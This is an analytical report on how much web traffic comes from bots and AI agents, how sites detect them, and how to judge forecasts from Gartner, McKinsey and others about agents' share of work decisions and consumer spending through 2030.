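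The 57.5% is a share of requests for web pages, and counting only those requests tends to raise the bots' share. When a person opens a page, the browser usually requests images, fonts and scripts as well, while a crawler may take only the text. FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* quotes an earlier Cloudflare estimate that bots produced around 30% of global web traffic. The two figures are probably shares of different totals, although FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared them in June as if the bots' share had nearly doubled in nine months. If people's browsers make three times as many requests per page as bots do, then bots that make 57.5% of page requests make only 31% of all requests.

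Imperva's 53% figure covers a whole year. The company protects sites against bots, so its customers may attract more attacks than the average site. The full version of its report, Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), divides the total into 40% from malicious bots and 13% from harmless ones. People's share of traffic ranged from 16% in entertainment and the arts to 73% in gambling, so the total depends on which industries Imperva's customers are in.

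HUMAN Security, which sells fraud detection, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions on its customers' sites in 2025. Automated traffic grew by 23.5% and human traffic by 3.1%. The company says its data doesn't represent the whole internet.

Hunter (2026), *AI and bots have officially taken over the internet, report finds*, forwards an article in which Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, told CNBC that counts of bots based on the names they give themselves are "very noisy estimates" that depend on the sample. Osmonbekov (2026), *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, quotes PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang, who notes that no company can see activity across the entire web. Averaging the Cloudflare and Imperva figures, which gives about 55%, wouldn't solve this because it would mix page requests in one month with a year of traffic on a different set of sites.

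All three companies sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit when site owners worry about bots. But they agree that bots make up about half of the traffic they see, or somewhat more.

### A crossover forecast for 2027

In March 2026, at the SXSW conference, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that AI bot traffic would exceed human traffic by 2027. On 3 June, he wrote that bots had already passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history" and credited the growth of agentic traffic. He had first expected the crossover at the end of 2027 and then in early 2027. Asked about the exact date, he called the data "a bit messy".

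Cloudflare's earlier figures cast doubt on the claim that this was the first time bots overtook people. Its review of 2025 attributed 43.5% of page requests to people, 47.9% to bots unrelated to AI, 4.5% to Google's main crawler and 4.2% to other AI bots, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Bots therefore made about 56.5% of requests, only one percentage point less than in June 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that people's share had risen to 47% by 2 December, which still left bots with a majority. Unless Cloudflare changed its method, bots had overtaken people well before Prince's March forecast.

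According to Imperva, bots overtook people as the larger source of web traffic in 2024, but the change was not steady. People's share was 54% in 2015, rose to 63% in 2019 and fell to 49% in 2024. Bots already made up 46% of traffic in 2015, years before people could use language models to shop online.

Whether the forecast came true early also depends on whether Prince meant all bots or only AI bots. CNBC reported it as a forecast about AI bots, but no figure here shows that AI bots alone have overtaken people. The June figure covers every kind of bot, and AI bots made up less than 9% of Cloudflare's page requests in 2025, even including Google's crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI.

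Bots' share of traffic can also rise because people browse less. If people and bots each made half of all page requests, a 26% fall in human requests would raise the bots' share to 57.5%, even if bots made no more requests than before. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some heavily crawled categories, as people got answers from AI instead of visiting sites. But human traffic on HUMAN Security's network grew slightly in 2025.

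Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, made the much bolder forecast in August that bots would generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). *Cloudflare* (Manic, 2026) gives the time frame as five years. In June, bots made about 1.35 requests for every human one, so the ratio would have to grow 3.7-fold every year to reach 1,000 in five years. On HUMAN Security's network, it grew by about 20% in 2025. At that rate, bots would make a little over three requests for every human one after five years.

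### Crawlers, attack bots and a few agents

Automated traffic includes programs with very different purposes. The shares below come from different networks and are calculated from different totals, so they can't be added together.

| Type | What it does | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Copies pages in bulk to train AI models | 52% of requests from crawlers that Cloudflare sorts by purpose, June 2026 |
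| Search crawler | Indexes pages so that a search engine can list them | Google's crawler, which also serves AI, made 4.5% of Cloudflare's page requests in 2025 |
| AI scraper | Fetches current information, such as a price, for an AI product | 24% of HUMAN Security's AI-driven traffic, December 2025 |
| Malicious bot | Tries stolen passwords, tests stolen cards or copies content without permission | 40% of Imperva's traffic, 2025 |
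| AI agent | Navigates sites, fills in forms or buys things for a user | 1.7% of HUMAN Security's AI-driven traffic, December 2025 |

Akamai (2026), which delivers web content for other companies, also reported that training crawlers remained the largest group of AI bots on its network in 2025. At Cloudflare, a further 36% of the crawler requests came from bots that mix search, training and agent use, so that share may include some agent activity.

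HUMAN Security's 1.7% is agents' share of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, not of all automated traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN Security's chief executive, Stu Solomon, as saying that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic and about half was not human. But by the report's figure, if half of all traffic is automated, agents could make up at most 0.85% of the total, even if AI systems produced all the automated traffic. Solomon may have rounded the 1.7% and applied it to all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic.

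The true share was probably far lower. AI bots made 4.2% of page requests at Cloudflare in 2025. If agents made 1.7% of those requests, they made about 0.07% of all page requests, or one in 1,400. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two networks that use different definitions. Agents' share would have had to grow 14-fold to reach 1%.

The growth of 7,851% means that agent traffic was almost 80 times its level a year earlier. HUMAN Security notes that it started from a very low base. The company's figures also make it possible to work out how much each type contributed to the growth of AI-driven traffic during 2025. Setting January's total at 100 gives:

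| Type | January 2025 | December 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 |
| AI scrapers | 10 | 69 | 59 |
| AI agents | Close to 0 | 5 | 5 |

Agents therefore contributed less than 3% of the increase, although their traffic grew fastest. They are unlikely to have caused the crossover unless their traffic grew very sharply in the first half of 2026. HUMAN Security reports that agent traffic kept rising in early 2026 but doesn't give a figure.

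The answer also depends on what counts as an agent. When someone asks ChatGPT about current events, it may open several web pages. HUMAN Security appears to class these visits as scraping, since ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches pages for a user, accounted for 31.8% of the year's AI-driven traffic and scrapers for 31.9%. If all scrapers counted as agents, agents' share in December would rise from 1.7% to about 26%. These scrapers do work for users, but they mostly read pages, so few of their visits involve a decision that takes effect outside the chatbot.

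Some company statements don't make these distinctions. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" and cite as evidence that more than half of traffic is non-human. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) went further and attributed the whole 57.4% in Cloudflare's data that day to "agentic bots". That would count every search crawler and password-guessing program as an AI agent. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) is more careful. It describes more than half of traffic as automated and agents as the fastest-growing part, which could still be a tiny part.

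### How websites recognise bots

The simplest way to measure traffic from AI agents is to read the user-agent string, the name a program sends with each request. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, sends the name GPTBot. But any program can send any name. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. Manic found that the largest "AI crawler" on their own site was a program that used a nonprofit's name while searching for login details. Bots can also look like human visitors by sending the name of an ordinary browser. In Imperva's data, 41% of malicious bot traffic used Chrome's name.

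A website can also check the network address behind a request. If a visitor calls itself GPTBot but its address doesn't belong to OpenAI, the name is probably false. Addresses are less helpful for visitors that don't identify themselves, because bots can route their requests through home connections, and privacy services such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay hide the addresses of real people.

A visitor's behaviour can also help distinguish bots from people. A visitor who opens 40 product pages in ten seconds and fills in a form instantly is unlikely to be a person. But Chang (2026) warns in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age* that malicious bots now imitate human browsing patterns. Detectors also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which systems wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of real traffic.

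Such errors matter most when agents are rare. Suppose agents make 100 of every 100,000 visits, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 7% of human visits. It would flag 7,093 visits, and a site that counted them all as agent visits would estimate agent traffic at about 71 times its true level.

Signed requests offer stronger proof of identity. The company behind an agent creates two linked digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. A program that copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works this way. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same approach to let shops check whether Visa has approved an agent and whether the agent is there to browse or pay.

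Thales expects signatures to let site owners measure approved agents, limit their access or charge them for it. Counting signed requests gives only a minimum for agent traffic, because an agent that doesn't sign its requests may look like a person or an unknown bot. The count will also rise as more companies adopt the standards, even if people don't use agents more. Better detection raises counts in a similar way. Thales reports that the number of AI-driven attacks it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day, but according to a footnote, it also expanded its coverage of AI bots that year.

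A valid signature identifies the agent's operator, but not the user's intentions. A thief could give a perfectly legitimate shopping agent a stolen card.

### Agents that look like people or thieves

The hardest agents to count work inside an ordinary browser. In browsers with a built-in agent, such as Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, the agent can use accounts the person has already signed in to. If the browser runs on the person's own computer, the requests also come from their usual network address. A person might log in, let the agent compare hotels and then finish the booking themselves, and the website may record the whole visit as human. Missing these agents matters more now that most agentic orders on Forter's network go through ordinary store pages.

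Sites can also mistake a customer's agent for a fraudster's. Moving quickly through a shop, filling in forms automatically and checking out at once are typical signs of fraud, but *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) notes that they are now normal for a shopping agent. HUMAN Security describes a case of suspected fraud in which someone used an AI browser agent to try one card after another. Over two sessions, the agent made 11 attempts to add a card and 6 attempts to pay, then turned to loyalty points. An honest customer's agent might also try a second card after the first one fails, so a site couldn't tell the two apart from the early steps alone.

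If a site blocks an honest agent, the visit may be counted as malicious bot traffic. The 40% of traffic that Imperva's report attributes to malicious bots could therefore include agents working for real customers, and the 47% it attributes to people could include undetected agents. Imperva counts only AI traffic that identifies itself or that its systems can detect, and believes that much more remains unverified.

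### One purchase, hundreds of requests

Even a perfect count of agents' requests wouldn't show how many decisions people delegate. Suppose ten people each buy a pair of shoes. Nine look at five pages each, which makes 45 requests. The tenth uses an agent that opens 300 pages to compare prices. The agent makes 87% of the 345 requests but only 10% of the purchases, and its user may still have approved that purchase.

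The shop then offers agents a direct connection to its catalogue, and the agent needs only five requests to make the same purchase. The agent's share of requests falls from 87% to 10%. Anyone looking only at traffic would conclude that shoppers had nearly stopped using agents.

The NBC News article gives a more extreme illustration, in which a person browses five sites before a purchase and an AI service browses 5,000. Nobody appears to have measured this, but smaller multiples are common. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen, an AI research engineer at the company, estimates that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. The person has still delegated only one piece of research, however many pages the agent opens.

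Request counts can also greatly understate what agents do, because an agent that uses a company's API, a connection through which programs exchange data directly, needn't open any web pages. Osmonbekov reports that agents helped raise a measure of monthly API calls at Alpaca, which provides brokerage services to software developers, from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Request counts also don't measure the money involved, since one API call could place a large trade and 10,000 page views could lead to no purchase.

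### What traffic can reveal about delegation

The types of pages agents visit are more informative than the number of requests. In HUMAN Security's 2025 data, product and search pages accounted for 77% of agent traffic, account pages for 8.8%, login steps for 5% and checkout pages for 2.3%. Much of the agents' work on these sites was looking for things, which fits how people used Comet's agent for errands.

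Visits to account pages and login steps, almost 14% of the total, are a sign that users are giving agents access to their accounts. An agent usually needs a user's login to see past orders or change an address, so a rising share of these visits would suggest that people are giving agents more access. The evidence is imperfect because criminals also use agents to enter accounts, and some login attempts fail.

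AI agents' checkout visits are weaker evidence of delegated purchases than HUMAN Security suggests. The company describes the visits as transactions without direct human involvement, but an agent can abandon the purchase at checkout or, like Muse and ChatGPT, wait there for the user's approval.

Traffic data are most useful for tracking which sites agents visit and whether they are starting to visit new kinds, such as banks. Financial services received only 0.23% of the agent traffic on HUMAN Security's network in 2025. A sharp rise in that share could alert a regulator before agents moved much money, provided HUMAN Security's customers and detection methods stayed the same. The regulator would need records from the banks and the agents' developers to find out whether the agents were checking balances or making payments, and whether anyone had approved them.

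## Will AI agents make 15% of daily work decisions by 2028?

The best-known forecast comes from Gartner, an American company that sells research and advice on technology. On 21 October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that agentic AI would autonomously make "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. The forecast doesn't define what counts as a decision. Depending on the definition used, some companies may have passed 15% long ago, or the whole economy may still be far below it.

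### From autumn 2024 to autumn 2026

Gartner (2024) had published a similar forecast that March, expecting a third of interactions with generative AI services to involve autonomous agents or "action models" by 2028. It defined autonomous agents as systems that achieve defined goals "without repeated human intervention". The October forecast was about decisions at work, which are far more numerous than interactions with AI services. Neither forecast can be derived from the other, since a third of those interactions could amount to a tiny fraction of decisions at work.

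Gartner repeated its 15% forecast on 25 June 2025, with the same baseline and target date. The main news in that release was a prediction that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025).

Gartner doesn't appear to have publicly revised the 15% forecast in 2026. An analyst at Gartner Japan repeated the company's cancellation forecast unchanged on 26 August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

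Gartner's newer forecasts are mostly about other quantities. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments would use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government could meet that description with a single agent that renews parking permits. In a list of predictions from the autumn, Gartner (2026) forecast that people, companies and governments would create more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030. Neither figure is a share of decisions, so neither can confirm or contradict the 15% forecast.

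The most similar forecast is that AI agents will augment or automate 50% of business decisions by 2027. Gartner (2025) published it on 17 June 2025, eight days before repeating the 15% forecast. A manager who reads an agent's sales analysis and then sets a price has made an augmented decision, but not an autonomous one. The two forecasts are compatible if people still make most of the decisions in the 50%.

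### What Gartner has published about the number

Neither the October 2024 release nor the June 2025 one defines a decision, describes a sample or explains how Gartner arrived at 15%. The June release includes a poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, but the poll can't be the basis of the forecast, because Gartner ran it in January 2025, three months after the forecast first appeared, and asked about investment. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested conservatively.

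In the same forecast, Gartner expects 33% of enterprise software applications to include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Gartner's *Intelligent Agents in AI Really Can Work Alone. Here’s How* describes this as "enabling" the 15%. If every work decision passed through an application and all applications handled equally many, agents would have to make 45% of the decisions in the applications that include them to reach 15% overall. Since people make many decisions without any software, the actual share would have to be higher.

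SemiWiki's *Gartner Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* (2025), a summary of Gartner's longer report for clients, lists the 15% under "strategic planning assumptions". Gartner similarly recommended its forecasts of 17 June 2025 as "strategic assumptions" for planning over the next two to three years. Companies can use such assumptions to prepare. For example, an IT department might buy tools for supervising agents because of the 15%, and the purchase could be sensible whether the real share was 5% or 30%. The public releases give no probability or margin of error for the figure, and Gartner describes its research publications as the opinions of its research organisation and warns readers not to treat them as statements of fact. The 15% is therefore an expert opinion rather than a measurement or a statistical projection, and outsiders can judge it mainly by Gartner's past record and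 their own evidence.

### How the figure spreads

Companies that sell automation software often shorten the forecast when they use it to advertise copies of Gartner's reports. Slack's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* refers to 15% of "work decisions", omitting "day-to-day" and the 2024 baseline. Without "day-to-day", a forecast about routine matters seems to include hiring a director or closing a factory. People Matters, a trade publication for personnel managers, also dropped "at least", which turned a minimum into a point estimate.

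Some versions of the forecast can confuse readers about dates. *3 Must-Have Recommendations for Deploying AI Agents*, a page from the software company Tray.ai, gives the baseline as "zero today", which someone reading it in December 2026 could take to mean that agents still make no decisions. Camunda's *Agentic AI* quotes the forecast in full but credits it to a Gartner report from February 2025. A reader who also found the October release might think Gartner had studied the question twice, although both give the same number.

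The 50% forecast lost more of its meaning when it was reported. According to the headline of an article by Pollock (2025) on the news site techpartner.news, AI would automate half of business decisions by 2027. The article's first sentence includes the word "augmented", which the headline omits, but anyone who saw only the headline would expect the autonomous share in 2027 to be more than three times what Gartner forecast for 2028.

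### Why many projects can fail while the share rises

The cancellation forecast is about projects, while the 15% forecast is about decisions. Suppose a company starts ten agent projects. It cancels four experiments that together made 200 decisions a week and keeps six projects, one of which decides 50,000 refund requests a week. The company has cancelled 40% of its projects but lost less than 0.5% of its agents' decisions. Companies can also start new projects after cancelling old ones.

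Gartner's reasons for expecting cancellations are consistent with this. Its analyst Anushree Verma called most projects at the time early experiments, mostly driven by hype and often misapplied. She argued that models weren't mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own, a limitation that could still allow agents to make simple decisions.

Gartner's advice in the same release is harder to reconcile with the 15%. Verma recommended agents for work that needs decisions, but ordinary automation for routine workflows. A company that followed this advice would leave many of its simplest choices to ordinary automation, so those choices wouldn't count towards the agents' share.

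A forecast from May 2026 counts more directly against the 15% prediction than the cancellations do. Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels: those that observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of weaknesses discovered only after an incident. An agent demoted from the fourth level to the third may make the same choices as before, but a person has to approve each one, so none of them is autonomous. The effect on the total number of autonomous decisions could still be small, because the 40% includes any company that demotes even one agent out of fifty.

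### True already, likely or far off

| Verdict | "Decision" | "Day-to-day" | "Autonomously" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True already at some companies | Any action an agent takes | Whatever the company's software records | No person or monitor stopped it |
| Likely by the end of 2028 | The outcome of a case, such as a refund | Routine cases in customer service, IT support and programming | It took effect without a person's approval |
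| Far off | Any choice that affects the work, recorded or not | Everything that all workers decide on an ordinary day | As above |

Anthropic easily passes 15% on the first reading. Even if the company had 10,000 employees, its agents' billion decisions in August 2026 would come to about 3,200 per employee per day. To keep the agents' share below 15%, each employee would have had to make more than 18,000 decisions a day, or one every 1.6 seconds of an eight-hour day. But few of those agent actions resemble what a manager would call a decision.

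On the second reading, agents need to handle only a modest share of the kinds of work they already do. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention by 2029. If customer service made up a fifth of the routine cases, that alone would bring the agents' share to 16%. The 80% is itself a forecast, and for 2029 rather than 2028, but agents could fall well short of it and still reach 15% if they also handled enough cases in programming and IT support.

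The third reading is the most natural in ordinary English, and it makes the forecast very hard to meet. Nurses, bus drivers and teachers make choices all day that no agent takes part in. If half of all work decisions are of this kind, agents would have to make 30% of the rest to reach 15% overall, and not only at the companies that adopt new technology first. In a Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. If only those organisations used autonomous agents, and they accounted for 22% of all work decisions, agents would have to make 68% of the decisions there.

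### Starting from zero

The 0% baseline depends on Gartner's definition of agentic AI, which excluded chatbots such as the ChatGPT of 2024 because they couldn't make plans and act on them. But Gartner also estimated that a few applications already included agentic AI that year, so 0% is presumably rounded.

Zero is also an awkward starting point, because no percentage growth rate leads from zero to 15%. If the share rose in a straight line from the end of 2024 to the end of 2028, it would be 7.5% at the end of 2026. If it instead started at 0.01% and grew by the same factor every year, it would be about 0.4% at that point. Both paths reach 15% by the end of 2028, so the share in earlier years can't show whether the forecast is on course.

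The baseline also leaves out older automation, such as ad bidding. When an insurer replaces a rule-based claims program with an agent, the agents' share of decisions rises even though people make as many decisions as before. The share can also rise when vendors rebrand chatbots and older automation as agents, which Gartner calls "agent washing". Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine.

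Agents' share of spending gives an idea of how far they are from making 15% of decisions. Their share of Stripe's Black Friday payments was about 0.05%. Raising that to 15% would take a 300-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings, one every three months until the end of 2028. Agentic orders on Forter's network grew faster in autumn 2026, doubling four times in about three months, but Meta and OpenAI were launching their personal agents at the time. If the share instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as agents' sales did in Shopify's app, it would reach 15% in the second half of 2031.

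This comparison can't refute the forecast. People tend to hand over small decisions first, so the share of decisions could reach 15% while the share of spending is still far lower. But the autonomous share of spending starts below 0.05%, because Stripe's figure includes purchases that shoppers approved.

### The best case for 15%

Routine decisions are numerous, and most do little harm if they are wrong. A company that lets an agent grant refunds under $30 risks little on each one and can withdraw that authority the same day. Gartner's forecast counts decisions without weighting them by money, so each of these refunds counts as much as a merger. Companies also have a reason to start where approvals cause delays. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that agents would first gain authority in "approval-heavy, timing-sensitive workflows".

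Software development shows how quickly AI agents can take on more work. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, though people still approve the results. Changing a default setting can shift decisions to agents even faster, as when Anthropic made automated checks the default in its programming agent. A company that sells customer service software could similarly remove approval steps for thousands of clients in one update.

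Gartner (2025) predicted in August that 40% of enterprise applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. If that happens, and if these agents meet Gartner's earlier definition of agentic AI, the share will have passed the 33% forecast for 2028 about two years early.

However, an application can include an agent that isn't allowed to act alone. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and 75% said their organisations were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight, and only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance. Models have improved a lot since then, so trust may have grown too. For the forecast to come true, companies have to remove approval steps on a large scale in the next two years.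 Better models give them a reason to do this, but they may still choose to keep those steps.

### A rule for January 2029

A workable test has to use cases that companies already record, so it is narrower than Gartner's wording and misses choices made in informal conversation. It also has to count every click on "approve" as a human decision, because judges can find the click in a log but can't tell how carefully the person was reading. This will overstate people's control, as Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands suggests. The rule below takes its regions and minimum company size from Gartner's 2025 survey. It gives the forecast until the end of 2028 to come true, although "by 2028" could also mean the start of that year.

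1. By 30 June 2028, two judges draw 100 companies at random from business registers in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Each company must have at least 250 employees, and its chance of selection is proportional to its workforce. If a company refuses, the judges take the next one in the draw.
2. Each company lists every case that it closed in October 2028 in eight categories: customer service requests, refunds, supplier orders, invoices, expense claims, requests for access to computer systems, staff schedules and software changes. A closed case is one decision, however many steps it took. A case that fits two categories counts once.
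3. The judges draw 50 cases at random from each company, so that both examine the same 5,000.
4. A case counts as an agent's decision if an AI agent chose the outcome from at least two that its instructions allowed, and the outcome took effect before any person approved it. An AI agent is a system in which a language model selects the steps and carries them out through tools, whatever the vendor calls it.
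5. If a fixed rule, older software or a person determined the outcome, the case stays in the total but doesn't count as an agent's decision. If a person later reverses an agent's decision, it still counts as the agent's.
6. If the records don't show who chose the outcome or whether anyone approved it, the case doesn't count as an agent's decision. If this happens in more than 5% of cases, the test is void.
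7. Each judge classifies all the cases alone. The forecast came true if the average of their two percentages is at least 15%, and it failed if the average is lower. If nobody has completed the test by 31 January 2029, the forecast remains unresolved.

Taking 50 cases from every company prevents one firm with millions of support requests from deciding the result, but it leaves some imprecision. If the agents' share typically differs from company to company by about 20 percentage points, random sampling could move the result by about four points in either direction. A result of 14% would settle a bet under this rule, but the true share could still be above 15%.

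## What do forecasters expect agents to spend and decide by 2030?

Forecasts of what Americans will buy through AI agents in 2030 range from $190 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from what each forecaster counts. Most totals include purchases that an agent only helped to shape, so they are far broader than Stripe's count of $20 million in completed orders over the Black Friday weekend.

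### Completed purchases and influenced ones

The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey. *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025) estimates that agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of revenue in the United States and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide, for consumer goods alone. In its typical purchase, the agent presents a few options for approval before it pays, so a person may still make the final choice. A footnote attributes the estimate to US Census data and forecast adoption rates but doesn't give the rates. If adoption turned out half as high, the total would be about half as large.

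Descriptions of the forecasts have changed as the figures spread. In McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, agents "mediate" the same $3 trillion to $5 trillion. ICSC, the trade association for shopping centres, repeats the $1 trillion US figure as revenue "from agentic commerce". Axios' *AI is changing shopping* (2026) says AI-powered shopping could "drive" up to $1 trillion in retail spending, but also reports that AI doesn't make the final decision and that physical stores are increasingly the last step in deciding what to buy. If the $1 trillion includes purchases in stores, that part of it is not spending completed by agents.

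Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) estimates that AI agents will complete or influence $300 billion to $500 billion of American online sales by 2030, or 15% to 25% of the total. The estimate excludes purchases in which AI only helped with search. The closing line describes AI as "completing up to a quarter of transactions", but that figure is the top of the range and includes purchases that agents only influence.

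Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) forecasts that agents will account for $190 billion to $385 billion of online sales by 2030. The low figure is a 10% share, which the bank considers likely, and the high figure is an optimistic 20%. The bank doesn't specify whether an agent must complete the purchase for it to count. It estimated from a survey that 23% of Americans had bought something via AI in the previous month. The survey took place nine months before Muse launched, so most of those buyers probably placed their orders themselves.

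The most recent American forecast, from the research firm EMARKETER, is *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026). It forecasts that AI-driven sales will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion in 2030, or from about 3% of online sales to 15%. These sales include any order placed during a session in which the shopper used the retailer's own AI assistant (EMARKETER, 2026). For example, a pan counts if the shopper asked Amazon's assistant whether it was dishwasher-safe and then bought it. EMARKETER's *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* (2026) predicts that retailers' own tools will bring in most of these sales into 2030.

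That is hard to reconcile with an earlier EMARKETER forecast, *US Ecommerce Sales via AI Platforms Will Exceed $20 Billion in 2026*, in which sales through platforms such as ChatGPT pass $144 billion by 2029. If retailers' tools brought in more than that, the 2029 total would be more than $288 billion, almost what EMARKETER now expects for 2030. The firm has probably lowered its forecast for the platforms.

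Juniper Research uses the strictest definition. *El comercio agéntico podría mover 1,5 billones de dólares en 2030* (Pérez, 2026) describes agentic commerce as agents managing both the purchase and the payment, and reports that Juniper expects agents to carry out $1.5 trillion of transactions worldwide in 2030. That is at most half of McKinsey's world total, even though Juniper includes business purchases and McKinsey doesn't.

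Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 agents would "intermediate" 90% of business buying and that over $15 trillion of it would pass through agent exchanges. That is ten times Juniper's total for businesses and consumers together, and Gartner expects it two years sooner. Gartner gives no method and doesn't define "intermediate", so an agent that only forwards a purchase order might count. In the same list, Gartner predicts that 20% of monetary transactions will be programmable by 2030, meaning they can carry terms of use. This is meant to give agents "economic agency", but the prediction doesn't estimate how much they will spend.

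| Forecast | Published | What counts | Stated method | Forecaster's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey: $900 billion to $1 trillion in the US, 2030 | October 2025 | Consumer goods bought with an agent's help | Census data and adoption rates | Advises companies |
| Bain: $300 billion to $500 billion in the US, 2030 | December 2025 | Online purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete | None | Advises companies |
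| Morgan Stanley: $190 billion to $385 billion in the US, 2030 | December 2025 | Online spending through "agentic shoppers" | None for the total; a survey on current use | Serves investors and companies |
| EMARKETER: nearly $300 billion in the US, 2030 | September 2026 | Online orders linked to an AI platform or assistant | Surveys, web traffic and past trends | Sells forecasts |
| Juniper: $1.5 trillion worldwide, 2030 | September 2026 | Transactions that agents carry out | Not in Pérez's account | Sells forecasts |
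| Gartner: over $15 trillion worldwide, 2028 | October 2025 | Business purchases that agents "intermediate" | None | Sells research and advice |

### How fast spending would have to grow

Stripe's $20 million over four days is a rate of about $1.8 billion a year. This may be too high, because it comes from the busiest shopping weekend, or too low, because Stripe misses some purchases. The upper estimate of $100 million for all American agents that weekend gives about $9.1 billion a year. Reaching a forecast by 2030 takes four years of growth, so the amount has to multiply each year by

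(2030 amount ÷ 2026 amount)^(1/4)

The first two columns of results assume that agents complete every purchase in the forecast, which is stricter than most forecasters intended.

| Forecast for 2030 | Yearly multiple from $1.8 billion | Yearly multiple from $9.1 billion | Yearly multiple from the forecaster's own 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, US | 4.7 to 4.8 | 3.2 | No figure |
| Bain, US | 3.6 to 4.1 | 2.4 to 2.7 | 2.9 to 3.3, for the share of sales |
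| Morgan Stanley, US | 3.2 to 3.8 | 2.1 to 2.5 | No figure |
| EMARKETER, US | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Juniper, worldwide | Not comparable | Not comparable | 3.7 |

Bain's own multiple is rough because it compares a worldwide share of 0.2% in 2026 with an American share in 2030. EMARKETER's multiple is low because it starts from nearly $50 billion, about 27 times Stripe's annual rate. EMARKETER's forecast could come true through chat assistants on retailers' websites, even if agents still placed very few orders.

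Gartner's $15 trillion forecast has no measured starting point. To reach it from Stripe's rate, spending would have to grow about 90-fold in each of the next two years, so Gartner's term "intermediated" must cover much more than what Stripe counts.

The consumer forecasts are more plausible. Sales through agents in Shopify's app grew 3.3-fold in a year. If all American agent spending grew that fast until 2030, it would reach between $216 billion and $1.1 trillion, a range that includes most of the forecasts. But growth usually slows as a market gets larger. If spending grew 3.3-fold in the first year, then 2.5-fold, 2-fold and 1.6-fold, it would reach between $48 billion and $241 billion. That slowdown would reduce the total by a factor of about 4.5, which is close to the fivefold uncertainty about today's spending.

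Morgan Stanley has also worked through an example for 2028, according to 金融界's *AI智能体争夺30万亿美元消费市场* (2026). The example assumes that Muse has 100 million users who each make five requests a day, that one in ten requests is commercial, and that Meta earns 7 cents on each commercial request. Meta would then take in about $1.3 billion a year. If that were a 5% commission, Muse would be handling about $26 billion of purchases a year, 14 times Stripe's current annual rate for all agents. Muse had about 11 million accounts in November 2026, so it would need about nine times as many to reach 100 million users.

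In the same note, Morgan Stanley estimates a much larger total of $30 trillion for all the consumer spending that agent products could eventually bring online, from shopping to taxi rides. This is an estimate of the market's size, and Morgan Stanley gives no date by which agents will handle that spending.

### Forecasts about decisions

Gartner forecasts that at least 80% of governments will use agents for routine decisions by 2028, but the forecast doesn't include the share of decisions that agents will make. If ten governments each made a million routine decisions a year and eight of them gave 1% of those decisions to agents, the forecast would be correct even though agents made only 0.8% of the decisions. Gartner published the forecast with a survey of 138 government respondents, but the reported answers are about obstacles and priorities, such as old computer systems and citizens' trust,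 rather than how many decisions agents make.

In the same release, Gartner expects 70% of government agencies to require explainable AI and a human in the loop by 2029 for every automated decision that affects services to citizens. If "a human in the loop" means that a person must approve each decision, many of the decisions in the first forecast won't be delegated, but most still could be if people only handle appeals and exceptions.

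Citizens' agents may also increase the number of decisions governments have to make. Gartner expects that by 2030 agents will clog public services by finding benefits people qualify for and applying on their behalf. If applications double and a government lets an agent process the extra ones, it will have delegated half of its decisions, even if its staff decide as many cases as before.

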